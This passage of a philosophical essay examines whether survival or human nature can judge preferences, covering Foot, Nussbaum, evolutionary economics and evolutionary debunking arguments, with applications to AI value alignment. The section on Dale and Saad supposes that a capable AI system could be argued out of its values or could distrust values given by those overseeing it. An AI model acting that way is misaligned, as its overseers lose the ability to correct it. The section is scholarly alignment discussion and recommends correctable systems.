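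A moderate Humean could accept almost all of this, because the theory treats health as a means to whatever a person wants. It therefore needs few controversial premises, but it can't show that anyone's ultimate ends are wrong. Some ends don't even require survival. If the man in Hume's example wants only to avoid a scratched finger, the destruction of the world would achieve that, even though he would die.

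### Roots, stings and courage

Philippa Foot, in *Natural Goodness* (2001), and Michael Thompson began with how people evaluate plants and animals. Philosophy Experiments' *The Natural*, an interview with Foot, gives her definition of natural goodness as what a living thing needs "for its particular life". An oak with feeble roots is defective even if the gardener wanted a tree that would blow over. Schwartz (2017) explains that this judgment depends on how the individual relates to its species' form of life, not on anyone's purposes for it.

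On Thompson's account, "Worker bees have stings" describes how bees live, and it stays true even if many bees have lost theirs. It follows that a worker bee without a sting is defective. A wolf without a sting isn't, because stings have no place in the life of wolves. Foot added that the missing feature must do something for the creature. A blue tit without its blue patch is merely unusual, but a peacock without a bright tail is defective because the tail has a function.

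Foot then applied the same pattern to people. Levy (2009), in *Philippa Foot's Theory of Natural Goodness*, gives the example that human beings are naturally defective if they lack the mental capacity to learn a language or work together. More controversially, Foot claimed that moral faults are natural defects too, located in the will. People rely on one another's promises, so on Foot's view a man who sees no reason to keep his word has defective practical reasoning, much as an owl that can't see in the dark has defective eyes.

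For human beings, living well includes more than surviving and reproducing. Hendley (2009), in *Reassuring Ourselves of the Reality of Ethical Reasons*, finds Foot vague about what else it includes and turns to Rosalind Hursthouse, who judges the more sophisticated social animals by four ends: the individual's survival, the continuation of the species, characteristic pleasure and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of the group. By this standard, something seems wrong with Colin, who wants Ruth to fall ill, because groups function badly when members wish each other harm. Ruth's preference is bad for her survival but good for her pleasure. Hendley notes that a lucky smoker who stays healthy into old age doesn't show that the general advice against smoking is wrong.

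Foot stressed that human goods are diverse, so the theory lets people choose among many kinds of life. It may permit more than she wanted. Chrisoula Andreou, whom Hendley cites, argues that we should presume being "a mixed moral type" is naturally sound. If so, Colin could be spiteful now and then and decent the rest of the time without being defective.

### Nussbaum's list

Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) lists ten central capabilities, or things that people should be able to do or be: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotional attachment; practical reason; affiliation with others; a relationship with other species and nature; play; and control over one's surroundings. According to Gough's *Lists and thresholds*, her early work followed Aristotle in looking for the areas of experience in which nearly everyone has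 to make choices. Later she started from the idea of a life worthy of human dignity, and offered the list as political principles that people could accept without sharing a religion or philosophy.

Nussbaum holds that a society is unjust if people systematically fall below a minimum level in any of these capabilities, and that more of one doesn't compensate for the lack of another. But she asks governments to secure capabilities and to let adults decide whether to use them. A person who is fasting, unlike one who is starving, could choose to eat. A father's preference that his daughter never learn to read therefore fails the standard, since satisfying it would deprive her of a capability. The standard gives little basis for judging an adult who can read and prefers not to. In Ruth's case, it matters a good deal whether she could stop smoking if she chose to, but her addiction makes this hard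 to judge. Nussbaum also uses the list to criticise preferences shaped by deprivation.

Nussbaum's list is open to the usual charge of arbitrariness. Gough asks what would stop it from growing if people in two hundred countries helped to revise it. Nussbaum made some changes after discussions in India, but Gough says she never systematically tested the list against the values of the poor. She admits that people don't yet agree about including a relationship with animals and nature, and Gough finds it incredible that this should rank with bodily integrity.

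In her defence, such lists overlap a great deal. Sabina Alkire found thirty-nine lists of the dimensions of human development, and the nine she concentrated on had much in common. Nussbaum's resembles Doyal and Gough's, although neither side knew of the other's work when they began. This is some evidence that the lists aren't just personal taste, though it is weakened by the fact that most of the people who made them were scholars with similar interests.

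### Evolved values and the taste for sugar

Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that find out what humans value and act on it, so it requires a definition of "human values". In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Dearnaley proposes that human values are the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved as social animals. These include a liking for flowers and mild weather as well as for honesty and fairness. Some serve a person's own interests and those of her relatives, and others are compromises that make group life possible. The proposal assumes that selection formed these preferences, and Dearnaley concedes that evolutionary psychology is still far from describing them accurately.

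On this definition, human values rank only some outcomes. They clearly rank human survival above extinction, but they don't settle how far a society should limit individual rights for the sake of cohesion, and they barely apply, if at all, to abstract mathematics. A utility function u is compatible with human values if u(x) is greater than u(y) whenever those values rank x above y. Many functions are compatible, because nothing restricts the numbers for outcomes that human values don't rank. Dearnaley thinks an AI system should use one of these functions.

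Dearnaley also suggests treating survival as a hard constraint and flourishing as a soft one, because extinction is permanent. In its simplest form, this means rejecting every option that fails to secure survival and choosing the remaining option under which people flourish most. But every option carries some risk of extinction. Suppose one policy lets people live as they do now, with a one-in-a-million risk each year, and another cuts the risk to 0.9 in a million by keeping everyone underground. If survival always comes first, everyone should move underground. To avoid this conclusion, someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable, and evolutionary psychology doesn't determine that.

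Evolved tastes can also do harm once conditions change. People like sugar and fat because they evolved where both were scarce, and many now eat enough to cause diabetes and heart disease. Dearnaley expects AI systems to ask whether to respect such wants, replace them with the wants people would have if they had evolved for modern life, find a compromise, or develop better weight-loss drugs. The proposed definition counts the taste for sugar as a human value, so it can't be used to show that the taste is a mistake.

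Dearnaley accepts that evolutionary psychology doesn't really answer what to do when people's wants conflict with their health, but points out that societies do. They leave people alone when little is at stake, and nag and print warning labels when the danger grows. Most people want this, because they like sugar but don't want to die. When there is no easy fix, Dearnaley would have the AI discuss with people what they would want under the conditions of Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, and if they were also "more evolved". Dearnaley thus uses the evolutionary definition to decide which wants to start from, and better-informed preferences to correct those wants when they conflict with health.

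### From what people need to what they should want

Hume complained that moral writers move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Appeals to survival often do the same. Natural selection favoured creatures that tried to stay alive, but it doesn't follow that Ruth ought to try. The argument needs another premise, such as that people ought to want whatever keeps them alive. If the premise is true whatever Ruth wants, it gives her a reason that doesn't depend on her desires, and the biological facts don't establish that reason. If it is true only because she wants to live, the standard still depends on her preferences.

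Dearnaley avoids the problem by using "should" mostly to describe what people tend to judge, without claiming that any moral judgement is true. Doyal and Gough begin their argument about duties with an "ought". They argue that a society that holds people to duties assumes those people can fulfil them, so it is inconsistent to deny them what they need to do so. This is a good argument against neglecting people, but it concerns what others owe Ruth and leaves open whether she should look after her own lungs.

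Foot denies that there is a gap between facts and evaluations, because calling a root or a will defective is already an evaluation. The 2026 essay *Alignment to What?*, written within the natural-law tradition of Thomas Aquinas, applies a similar view to AI. It argues that preferences can't be the foundation for aligning AI systems, because they are unstable, people sometimes want what harms them, and without a further standard nobody can say what would improve a preference. It proposes that humans flourish by living according to human nature, and that we can discover what this involves through biology, psychology and medicine.

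The essay compares this to drawing a triangle, which ought to have three sides because of what a triangle is. But a child who draws four sides has made a mistake only if she was trying to draw a triangle. The essay's example of a heart that fails to pump blood is better, since the heart's function doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. Still, a person, unlike a heart, can consider doing something else. The objection applies to the step from defects like these to what a reasoning person morally ought to do, which the essay leaves to its sequel.

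The essay also answers Iason Gabriel, a philosopher who works on AI and has pointed out that stealing may be in a person's interest without being permissible. It replies that stealing is contrary to well-being, properly understood as the good of everyone concerned. That may be right, but medical facts alone wouldn't establish it, because a thief can be in good health. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) also makes human flourishing the goal of AI, but favours a pluralistic version that users help to write. This makes it harder to impose one theory of human nature on everybody, but it also lets people's preferences shape the standard meant to judge them.

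### The wolf that can ask why

John McDowell raised a difficulty for views like Foot's in *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995), before her book appeared. He imagines a wolf that acquires reason. It can agree that wolves need to hunt in packs and still ask why it should help, when it could hang back and take a share of the meat. "Wolves hunt together" is true of the species, but it doesn't settle what this wolf should do, just as "human beings have thirty-two teeth" doesn't settle how many teeth a particular person has. Any creature that can reason can ask whether to follow its nature.

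Hlobil and Nieswandt, in *Foot without Achilles' Heel*, answer that this misunderstands Foot, who never says that people should aim to be good specimens. If a friend helped me get a job, her help is my reason to thank her. Facts about human life explain why her help counts as a reason, because people couldn't get on well together if such things didn't count. I don't have to care about those facts, or even know them, to have the reason. Similarly, someone can draw a sound conclusion in mathematics without being able to prove that the rule of inference is valid.

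Hlobil and Nieswandt think no theory could give the wolf a reason to accept any standard of reasoning at all. Any such reason would itself depend on some standard, which the wolf could also question. So the wolf can have a reason to hunt, perhaps that the others are counting on it, without first having a reason to be a good wolf.

This defence convincingly shows that Foot's theory is coherent. It doesn't give an independent reason to believe that the wolf reasons badly when it hangs back, rather than in a way that is bad for other wolves. Hlobil and Nieswandt also admit that investigators can't identify flourishing people to study without already knowing something about good reasons, which they learn from their upbringing. Hlobil and Nieswandt are probably right that evidence about people's social and emotional needs still has an important role. But if someone brought up differently from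 the doctor counted different people as flourishing, research on human nature couldn't settle their disagreement by itself. The doctor would have to defend part of her standard before collecting data.

### Martyrs, patients and people without children

If a person's own survival is the standard, a woman who dies in a fire while rescuing a child made a terrible mistake, which hardly anyone believes. Foot could reply with a comparison from Peter Geach, who said that people need virtues as bees need stings. A bee may die from using her sting, but bees still need stings, and people need courage even though it kills some of them. This reply explains why the woman's courage was good, but it requires giving up the idea that a preference is mistaken whenever it threatens the life of the person who has it.

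Refusal of medical treatment is a harder case for theories of need. A patient who turns down a blood transfusion for religious reasons exercises her autonomy in a way that will end her life. Doctors who force the transfusion on her protect her health by overriding her autonomy, and Gough's claim that basic needs can't be traded off doesn't tell them what to do. Nussbaum would let an adult decide whether to use her capabilities, as when someone fasts but remains able to eat, but a patient who dies loses every capability on Nussbaum's list. A needs theorist can say that the patient is mistaken and still hold that the doctors must respect her refusal. But if she has lived by her religion for forty years, it is hard to see why facts about what her body needs should determine whether she is mistaken.

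Foot thought that being unable to have children is a natural defect but that choosing not to have them need not be, because other things in a human life, such as demanding work, can give someone a reason not to have a family. Doyal and Gough count reproduction among the conditions that a society must meet to last, along with production, passing on its culture and maintaining political authority. These are conditions on the group, so they don't require every member to have children. The society would die out if everybody chose childlessness, but not if one person did. By a standard based on survival, universal childlessness could therefore be bad even if no individual's preference could be shown to be wrong.

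### Whose survival counts

The verdict on these cases depends on whose survival is the standard. If the standard is the person's own survival, the rescuer was wrong. If it is her community's survival, she may have been right, but a village that lives by raiding its neighbours and brings up its children to enjoy raiding may be right too. If it is the survival of the species, neither the rescuer nor the village makes much difference.

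A standard based on the survival of a person's genes gives stranger results. Full siblings share on average half of the genes in which people differ. A man who dies to save three brothers therefore saves about one and a half copies of such a gene for each copy he loses. If he dies to save ten unrelated children, he saves almost none that they share with him by descent. This standard would approve of the first rescue and condemn the second, and I doubt anybody wants to be judged that way.

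Foot is partly protected from this because she distinguishes a feature's function in creatures' lives now from its role in the history of their species. A trait that helped ancient humans leave more descendants may do nothing for people today. Doyal and Gough choose the individual, because it is individuals who have goals and suffer harm. Dearnaley treats the human species as one society, and counts its members equally because a sense of fairness is one of our evolved values. Both choices are sensible, but biology only describes what happens to genes, people and populations, so choosing which of them matters is already a judgement about value.

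### How little survival rules out

A standard based on the survival of humanity would rule out the preference of Hume's man, but it would allow most people's preferences. Colin's malice and Ruth's smoking would both pass, because neither threatens the species. Humanity has survived even slavery, foot-binding and centuries of widespread tobacco use.

Survival may be enough of a standard for some purposes. People who agree about very little else usually agree that humanity shouldn't die out, so designers of a powerful AI system could reasonably make this one of its first constraints. They would still have to decide how the system should choose among the options that leave people alive.

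More detailed accounts of need give grounds for criticizing more preferences, but they are also easier to dispute. In *A Theory of Human Need*, a review of Doyal and Gough's book, Soper observes that the more a theory keeps to abstract goals, the less it offends relativists and the less useful it is for making policy. Relativists don't deny that people need to avoid serious harm, but they object when someone claims to know exactly what this requires.

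Des Gasper criticised Doyal and Gough's account of human needs as too narrow in some respects and too broad in another. It excludes sex and religion because people can take part in society without them, which Gasper calls parsimony. It also includes "critical autonomy", the ability to question the rules of one's own culture and to change them or leave. Gasper calls this over-reach, since a person can avoid serious harm without it. Gough says the criticism is fair, but thinks that separating ordinary from critical autonomy partly answers it.

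The same problem arises in deciding how much health is enough. Doyal and Gough measure basic needs against the best level that any country has achieved, rather than a bare minimum. In the late 1980s they judged that level to be Sweden's, with Costa Rica and Sri Lanka as more realistic models for poorer countries. If Ruth needs only enough health to hold a job and see her friends, she may be able to smoke for decades before her preference fails the standard. If she needs the best health she could realistically have, she should stop now, but the doctor would then have to explain why having a little less seriously harms her.

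## How far has survival shaped what people want?

Survival has influenced which preferences people have, even if it is a poor standard for judging them. Ruth wants food, warmth and company partly because wanting them helped her ancestors live long enough to have children. But she also wants cigarettes, which may kill her. Any account of how survival shapes preferences has to explain both desires.

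### Warmth, water and the set point

People soon fall ill if their body temperature moves more than a few degrees from 37°C. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose that animals find an outcome rewarding when it brings the body closer to a set point of this kind. In their model, an animal's drive, D, is the distance between the present state of its body and the ideal state. The reward, r, is the fall in drive:

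r = D(before) − D(after)

In the simplest version, the drive for temperature is the number of degrees away from 37. If a cold person warms up from 35 to 36, her drive falls from 2 to 1 and the reward is +1. For the same one-degree rise from 37 to 38, her drive rises from 0 to 1 and the reward is −1.

This version is too crude, because a degree of warmth is worth as much to someone who is freezing as to someone who is slightly chilly. Keramati and Gutkin therefore use a curved measure that also combines several needs:

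D = (Σ|hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the present level of something the body regulates, such as temperature or glucose, and hᵢ* is its set point. The exponent n is greater than m, and m is greater than 1. Suppose n is 4, m is 2 and the set point for temperature is 37. If temperature is the person's only need, warming from 34 to 35 is worth 5 and warming from 35 to 36 is worth 3. But if she is also two units short of food, warming from 35 to 36 is worth only about 1.5. Hunger makes her care less about the cold, much as it makes animals less interested in sex.

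Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises these rewards also keeps its body as near as possible to the set point, provided it gives less weight to later rewards. Without that discount, overheating by four degrees would subtract 4 and cooling down again would add 4, so the two would cancel out. If the animal cools down an hour later, and a reward an hour later counts for only 90 per cent as much, cooling down adds 3.6 and the animal is 0.4 worse off. This is a biological reason for some impatience over minutes and hours, but it doesn't settle how much Ruth should care about being seventy.

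An animal can't wait until it has digested a meal to find out whether it was worth eating. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the animal uses taste and smell to estimate what food or water will do for its body, and the estimate can be wrong. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that gave them water by mouth. They showed no interest in a second key that sent the same amount of water straight into the stomach, even though this quenches thirst just as well. Saccharin causes the opposite mistake, because it is sweet but has no calories. Keramati and Gutkin note that seeking reward keeps the body stable only if the estimates are right on average.

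The model reproduces these results in simulations, but it remains a hypothesis about how brains compute reward. It also covers only a small part of what people want. Nobody has found a set point that explains why people want to do crosswords or see a rival fall ill. Even where the body does have set points, some people prefer to fast or swim in icy lakes despite the discomfort that regulation causes.

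### Why people want more than children

Natural selection favours whatever leads to more descendants, so it may seem odd that people care about anything else. In theory, a creature could want only descendants and treat food and sex as means to them. Economists who study the question often compare evolution to an employer designing a worker's pay. The comparison is shorthand for a process in which people whose wants led them to have more surviving children passed on those wants more often.

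Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) show in *Information, evolution and utility* that a creature that understood the world perfectly would do best by wanting only descendants. But our ancestors understood very little. The chance that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth is about 2 per cent, and varies with health and age. A mutation can easily make a desire stronger, but it would take a great many mutations to produce a brain born knowing such facts. Similarly, people who happened to like the right foods did well without knowing anything about vitamins.

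People also could not have learned these things by counting their children. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, imagine a choice between two ways of living. The first gives two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and the second reverses these chances. Someone who tries each once, then chooses the one that produced more offspring and tosses a coin if they tie, will choose the worse way a third of the time and can expect about 1.56 offspring from that choice. Someone born with a taste for the better way can expect 1.67, about 7 per cent more, and that advantage compounds with each generation.

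However, people can't inherit knowledge of where to find fruit in a given week. Robson and Robalino therefore expect selection to produce general wants, such as for a varied diet, and individuals to work out for themselves how to satisfy them.

Samuelson and Swinkels use the same reasoning to explain temptation. Our ancestors were often right when they thought a hunt was too dangerous, because they could see the herds and the weather. They were more often wrong when they thought they could safely leave the meat in front of them, because they could tell little from several good years about whether the next would bring a famine. Selection would then favour people who could easily decide against hunting but felt bad about leaving food they could see uneaten. This may be why cashews are harder to resist on the coffee table than in the pantry.

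The pressure to survive may also explain why the cafeteria customer takes cake or fruit, whichever she sees first. An economist who corrects for the order of display could be removing a response that once helped people survive. That is no reason for her to eat the cake, since she is unlikely to face a famine, but it makes it less likely that a consistent set of preferences underlies her choices.

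Wanting to do as well as other people could have a similar origin. Samuelson (2004), in *Information-Based Relative Consumption Effects*, argues that selection could make people care about what others consume because this helps make up for incomplete knowledge of the environment. If the neighbours keep coming home with more fruit, there is probably more fruit to be found. Robson and Robalino use a concern with status to explain why people both insure themselves and buy lottery tickets. They also mention that good hunters may have been especially desirable mates, in which case a concern with status would have helped people attract mates as well as learn about their environment.

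### Why getting what you want stops feeling special

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, Luis Rayo and Gary Becker (2005) start from two limits on the brain. It can produce only so much happiness, and a person can't notice very small differences in how happy she expects to be. They argue that under these limits natural selection would favour happiness that adapts to circumstances, like an eye adjusting to the dark.

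Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 1 and a forager can't detect differences below 0.05. If her happiness rises evenly as her day's haul goes from 0 to 100 pieces of fruit, three extra pieces add only 0.03, so she can't tell a good plan from a slightly better one. In a season when every haul falls between 40 and 60, she would choose better if her happiness rose from 0 at 40 pieces to 1 at 60, because three pieces would then add 0.15. If hauls in the next season fall between 70 and 90, the range has to move up. Otherwise she would be perfectly happy every day and have no reason to look for a better tree.

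In Rayo and Becker's own, more extreme solution, happiness jumps from its lowest to its highest value at a single benchmark. The benchmark moves with what the person can expect to achieve, which she judges from her own past results and those of her peers. In their model, habit and envy therefore have the same explanation, and people get used to their neighbours' success as well as their own.

A survey by David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman (1998) is consistent with this account. Students in Michigan and California were about equally satisfied with their lives, but the Michigan students expected Californians to be much more satisfied. *The Evolution of Decision and Experienced Utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2010) suggests that selection may have favoured this tendency to overestimate how satisfying a choice will be. If satisfaction adapts in this way, it is a poor guide to whether someone's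 circumstances have improved. Someone may feel no happier than she did ten years ago and still strongly prefer her life now.

These models describe hunter-gatherers and assume that selection had time to find the best arrangement. They show that certain wants would have been useful, but not that selection produced them. Vromen (2003), in *Why the economic conception of human behaviour might lack a biological basis*, criticised Robson's earlier work for ignoring relevant ideas from other evolutionary theorists. Rayo and Becker do cite evidence that young children, and people in every known culture, get used to what they have and compare themselves with others. This makes it plausible that these tendencies are inherited, but it doesn't favour Rayo and Becker's explanation over others.

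### How a costly preference survives

Biologists call it evolutionary mismatch when an evolved want becomes harmful in new conditions, as the taste for sugar has. Ruth's smoking is another case, because nicotine stimulates dopamine cells in the brain without supplying anything her body needs. Contraception affects selection even more directly. For most of human history, people who wanted sex usually had children whether or not they wanted them, but now they can have sex without having children. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, observe that as incomes rose in modern times, people had fewer children and consumed more of other things.

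Selection can remove a preference that reduces how many descendants people leave, but it may take a long time. In a hypothetical population, two groups of equal size differ in one preference, which children always take from their parents. Members of the first group leave half as many descendants as members of the second. The first group's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3 after one generation and to 1/33, or about 3 per cent, after five. But few preferences halve the number of a person's descendants. If the first group left only 5 per cent fewer, it would take about 68 generations, or some 1,700 years, to fall to the same share.

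Conversion can stop the decline. If a tenth of the second group's children adopt the first group's preference in each generation, the first group's share settles at 20 per cent. Suppose the first group has 20 people and the second has 80, and those in the second have one child each. The first group has 10 children and the second has 80, of whom 8 convert, leaving 18 and 72. The first group is still a fifth of the total. Even if the first group had no children, converts would keep its share at 10 per cent.

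The Shakers come close to this last case. They were a Christian sect that required celibacy, and some of them moved from England to America in 1774. By a common estimate, they had about 4,000 members at their peak in the mid-nineteenth century. By the 2020s only two or three remained, at Sabbathday Lake in Maine. Their preference for celibacy had lasted about 250 years because they recruited adults and took in orphans, all born to outsiders, and the community dwindled when it stopped attracting enough converts.

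Today a preference for few or no children is widespread. According to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, fertility in more than half of all countries is below 2.1 children per woman, which is about the level needed to keep a population stable without migration. South Korea's rate in 2024 was about 0.75, at which each generation would be little more than a third the size of the one before. Selection should gradually make the desire for a large family more common if children inherit it from their parents, but they may copy their friends instead. *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility* (Schulz, 2014) makes the general point that in a species with culture, a preference for what is popular or entertaining can spread even if it reduces the number of descendants.

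The existence of a preference is poor evidence that it helps anyone survive or reproduce. It may be left over from past conditions, it may do too little harm for selection to have removed it, or it may spread by imitation faster than selection can reduce it.

### When wanting and liking come apart

What people want may not even be a guide to what they enjoy. Rats, at least, can want something that does them no good. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats with electrodes in certain parts of the brain would repeatedly press a lever to give themselves a small electric current. In later experiments, some of Olds's rats pressed the lever thousands of times an hour. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave rats one hour a day in which they could press one lever for food or another for stimulation, and some pressed for stimulation for so much of the hour that they ate too little to survive.

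The psychologist Kent Berridge came to doubt many scientists' assumption that the current felt wonderful. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet, as human babies do, and gape when they taste something bitter, so an experimenter can estimate how much a rat likes a taste. In 1989 Berridge and his colleagues studied rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of their brains. These rats would have starved if nobody had fed them, but they licked their lips as much as normal rats when the experimenters put sugar water in their mouths. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein used electrical stimulation to make rats eat more, but the rats showed no more signs of liking the food.

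Berridge concluded that wanting and liking depend on partly separate brain systems, and that dopamine produces the wanting. Dopamine's role is still in dispute, and Robson and Robalino contrast his view with that of Wolfram Schultz, who thinks dopamine's central role is in learning. They tentatively connect pleasure with the brain's opioids, but they also cite a 2017 experiment in which people's brains released opioids after both unappetising and tasty meals. Opioid release therefore can't be a simple measure of enjoyment.

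In a 2020 study, Sebastian Korb and colleagues looked for the same separation in people. They gave each of 131 volunteers a drug that blocks dopamine, a drug that blocks opioids, or a placebo, then offered them food and gentle touch. Volunteers on either drug made less physical effort to get the rewards, but only those on the opioid blocker showed less pleasure in their faces when they received a reward they liked. This partly supports Berridge, although the opioid blocker affected both wanting and liking. Neither drug changed how much the volunteers said they wanted or liked the rewards, so it is unclear how much difference they noticed.

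If Ruth's craving has outgrown her enjoyment, her daily purchases make smoking look more pleasant for her than it is. If she says she smokes for pleasure but finds, by paying attention, that she barely enjoys most of her twenty cigarettes, her preference for those cigarettes is a mistake about means, which even Hume's followers can criticise. But some smokers do enjoy smoking, and the research doesn't count against their preference.

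### Does a value's history discredit it?

If selection has influenced people's values, they may have less reason to trust them. Sharon Street, the critic of Parfit's Tuesday case, made the best-known argument for this in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She aimed it at realists, who think some things are worth wanting whatever anyone's attitude to them. Realists have to explain how selection is related to these truths. If there is no relation, it would be a remarkable coincidence if selection had led people to the right values. If there is one, the obvious suggestion is that ancestors who recognised the truth had more surviving children. Street prefers a simpler explanation, which is that people who felt they ought to feed their children raised more of them, and would have done so whether or not the feeling was correct.

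Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate this kind of reasoning with a case adapted from Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, and one baobab species does grow wild in Australia, but you have lost your reason for believing it. In a debunking argument, selection plays the role of the pill, causing people to hold values whether or not those values are true. Street herself concludes that values depend on people's attitudes. On her view, if human beings had evolved differently, different things would have been valuable for them, so there is no independent truth for them to have missed.

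David Enoch replied in 2011 that survival, or something closely connected with it, is at least somewhat good. If so, selection pushed people towards valuing things that help them survive, and thereby towards some things that really are good. This could happen without anyone perceiving the truth. But selection would have made people think survival was good even if it wasn't, so Enoch relies on one of the beliefs in dispute. His defenders answer that people can't show their eyesight is reliable without using their senses either. They have a point, but an eye test can show that someone's sight is poor, and it is hard to see what could have shown Enoch that survival was worthless.

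Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012) accept that evolution undermines some values, including egoism, but think it does not undermine impartial concern for everybody. Natural selection is unlikely to have favoured caring as much about a stranger's child as about one's own, so they think people must have reached this view by reasoning. The contrast is plausible, but a value can lack an evolutionary explanation and still be false, and concern for strangers may have grown out of sympathies that evolved among neighbours.

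Other critics say the argument would cast doubt on too much, because selection also shaped the abilities that people use in science and philosophy, including those they need to follow Street's argument. Katia Vavova pointed out in 2014 that nobody can show that people's values are probably mistaken without some idea of which values are correct. Someone who sets aside every belief about what is good cannot tell whether evolution led people towards it or away from it.

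Street's argument also depends on how much selection has influenced a given value. Selection has probably had a strong influence on people's aversion to pain and love for their children. It seems to have had much less influence on preferences for celibacy, smoking or having no children, because these spread or persist even though they reduce the number of descendants. A critic who wants to debunk these preferences needs a different history, such as why Ruth started smoking at fourteen.

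Evolutionary debunking threatens some standards for preferences more than others. It barely affects Hume's followers, who never claimed that preferences could be true. It matters more to anyone who believes in reasons that don't depend on desires, and to those who judge preferences by whether they help people stay alive. Selection would produce the belief that people ought to survive in any creature capable of such beliefs. This doesn't make the belief false, but its defenders can't cite how natural and universal it seems as independent support.

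### What debunking means for aligning AI

Dale and Saad ask how such arguments bear on the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems act on appropriate values. If every human value were hopelessly mistaken, designers would have nothing to aim at. Telling a system to follow the true moral theory wouldn't help, because designers would be relying on their own suspect values in choosing that instruction. Dale and Saad think such sweeping arguments are the least plausible. A narrower argument might still matter to designers, such as one claiming that people discount the interests of digital minds only because their ancestors never had to cooperate with any.

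Having the system follow people's preferences doesn't avoid the issue if it is to follow what they would prefer with full information, because that information includes where their preferences came from. Some people would give up a preference if they learned that it evolved to help their ancestors compete with other tribes, and others would keep it. The system would have to predict who would do which. Dale and Saad add that beliefs about moral truths can be open to debunking even if those truths depend on people's attitudes. Suppose that what is right is whatever people would accept after informed reflection, and someone believes that wasting food is always wrong. If people would drop this belief once they understood its evolutionary origin, then evidence that it has that origin counts against it.

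A capable AI system might also change its values when it meets one of these debunking arguments. If its designers keep such arguments out of its training, it may first encounter them once it is in use. Dale and Saad doubt that designers could hide them for long, since the premises are scattered across biology and philosophy and a clever system could combine them. Training a system to accept every debunking argument would be worse, because anyone could then talk it out of its values. A system might also notice that its values came from people who were trying to control it, and distrust those values for that reason.

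Dale and Saad recommend building AI systems that people can correct, and that change their values too little rather than too much. They reason that a wrong change in a powerful system could be catastrophic, whereas people can usually make up for a delay. They propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. They imagine testing this with three copies of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, trained to respond as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a believer in common-sense morality. The copies would read invented evidence that the belief that early death is bad evolved for reasons unconnected with moral truth. They would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is imaginary. If the vote had to be unanimous, a single member could prevent the killing.

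Dale and Saad describe this test but don't report that anyone has run it. Three copies of one model share the same training data, so the same argument could easily mislead all of them despite their different roles. Members built separately would be a better safeguard. Dale and Saad also concede that doing nothing isn't always safe, for instance when the system is driving a car on a highway.

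## Is it a defect to want what is easy to get?

Suppose Ruth tries three times to quit smoking and fails each time. She then decides she never much wanted to quit. She feels better because she no longer wants something she can't manage, but her lungs are no healthier. Some philosophers think a person who adapts like this has gone wrong. Others think it is often sensible to want what one can get.

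### Changing the world or changing the preference

Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* starts from the fact that a preference is satisfied when it matches the world, so someone can produce a match by changing either the world or the preference. If a woman has a banana and would prefer an apple, someone can give her an apple or get her to prefer the banana. Under preference utilitarianism, the theory that people should bring about as much preference satisfaction as possible, neither method is better.

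Sometimes it seems right to change a preference rather than satisfy it. Zinke imagines a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that no lessons will improve. Her parents might do best to interest her in painting. But if a man is starving, we should feed him rather than persuade him to look forward to death.

A simple score shows why the theory has trouble with the starving man. Suppose a woman has ten equally strong preferences, six of them satisfied, and her score is the number satisfied minus the number frustrated, which is 2. If a friend satisfies the other four, her score rises to 10. If a hypnotist deletes those four instead, it rises to 6. The hypnotist can then raise it to 10 by giving her four new preferences for things that are already the case, such as that the last dinosaur died on the day it did. Her score is then the same as if her friend had helped her,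 although none of her four frustrated preferences was ever satisfied.

Zinke describes a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes everyone's frustrated preferences and makes them want, as strongly as possible, whatever is the case. Preference utilitarianism seems to require us to plug one another into it. One objection is that most people want others to leave their preferences alone, but Zinke replies that the machine could change that wish first. If someone wanted nobody to interfere with any of her preferences, including that one, the machine would violate that preference by changing it. Even then, all the new satisfactions could outweigh the single violation.

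Zinke suggests a rule that would avoid the machine, which is to satisfy the preferences people actually have and change them only when satisfying them is impossible. But the reasons for adopting this rule, such as respect for people's autonomy, don't come from preference utilitarianism. The rule also needs a careful definition of "impossible". A girl whose village has no school can't satisfy her wish to study unless her neighbours build one, and whether that counts as impossible depends on how much she can reasonably ask of them.

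The philosopher Christoph Fehige avoids the hypnotist problem in a different way. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* summarises his view that a frustrated preference is bad, but a satisfied one is no better than no preference at all. In Fehige's example, someone gives Kate a pill that makes her want the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House to be red, and also paints the tree red. Fehige thinks this does her no good. On his view, the woman with ten preferences starts with a score of minus 4, and the hypnotist can't raise it by giving her new preferences or use them to make up for violating her wish to be left alone.

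But Fehige's view ranks mere deletion level with the friend's help. Both score 0, whereas the simple score gave the help 10 and deletion 6. His view also implies that an empty world is better than a world full of happy people in which one person has one frustrated preference, and several critics reject it for this sort of reason. Someone could agree that frustration is bad and still count satisfaction as good. *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists* (Heathwood 2022) defends frustration as the bad that corresponds to the good of satisfaction. Counting both restores the friend's advantage over mere deletion, but it also lets the hypnotist raise the score again by adding preferences.

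### The fox and the grapes

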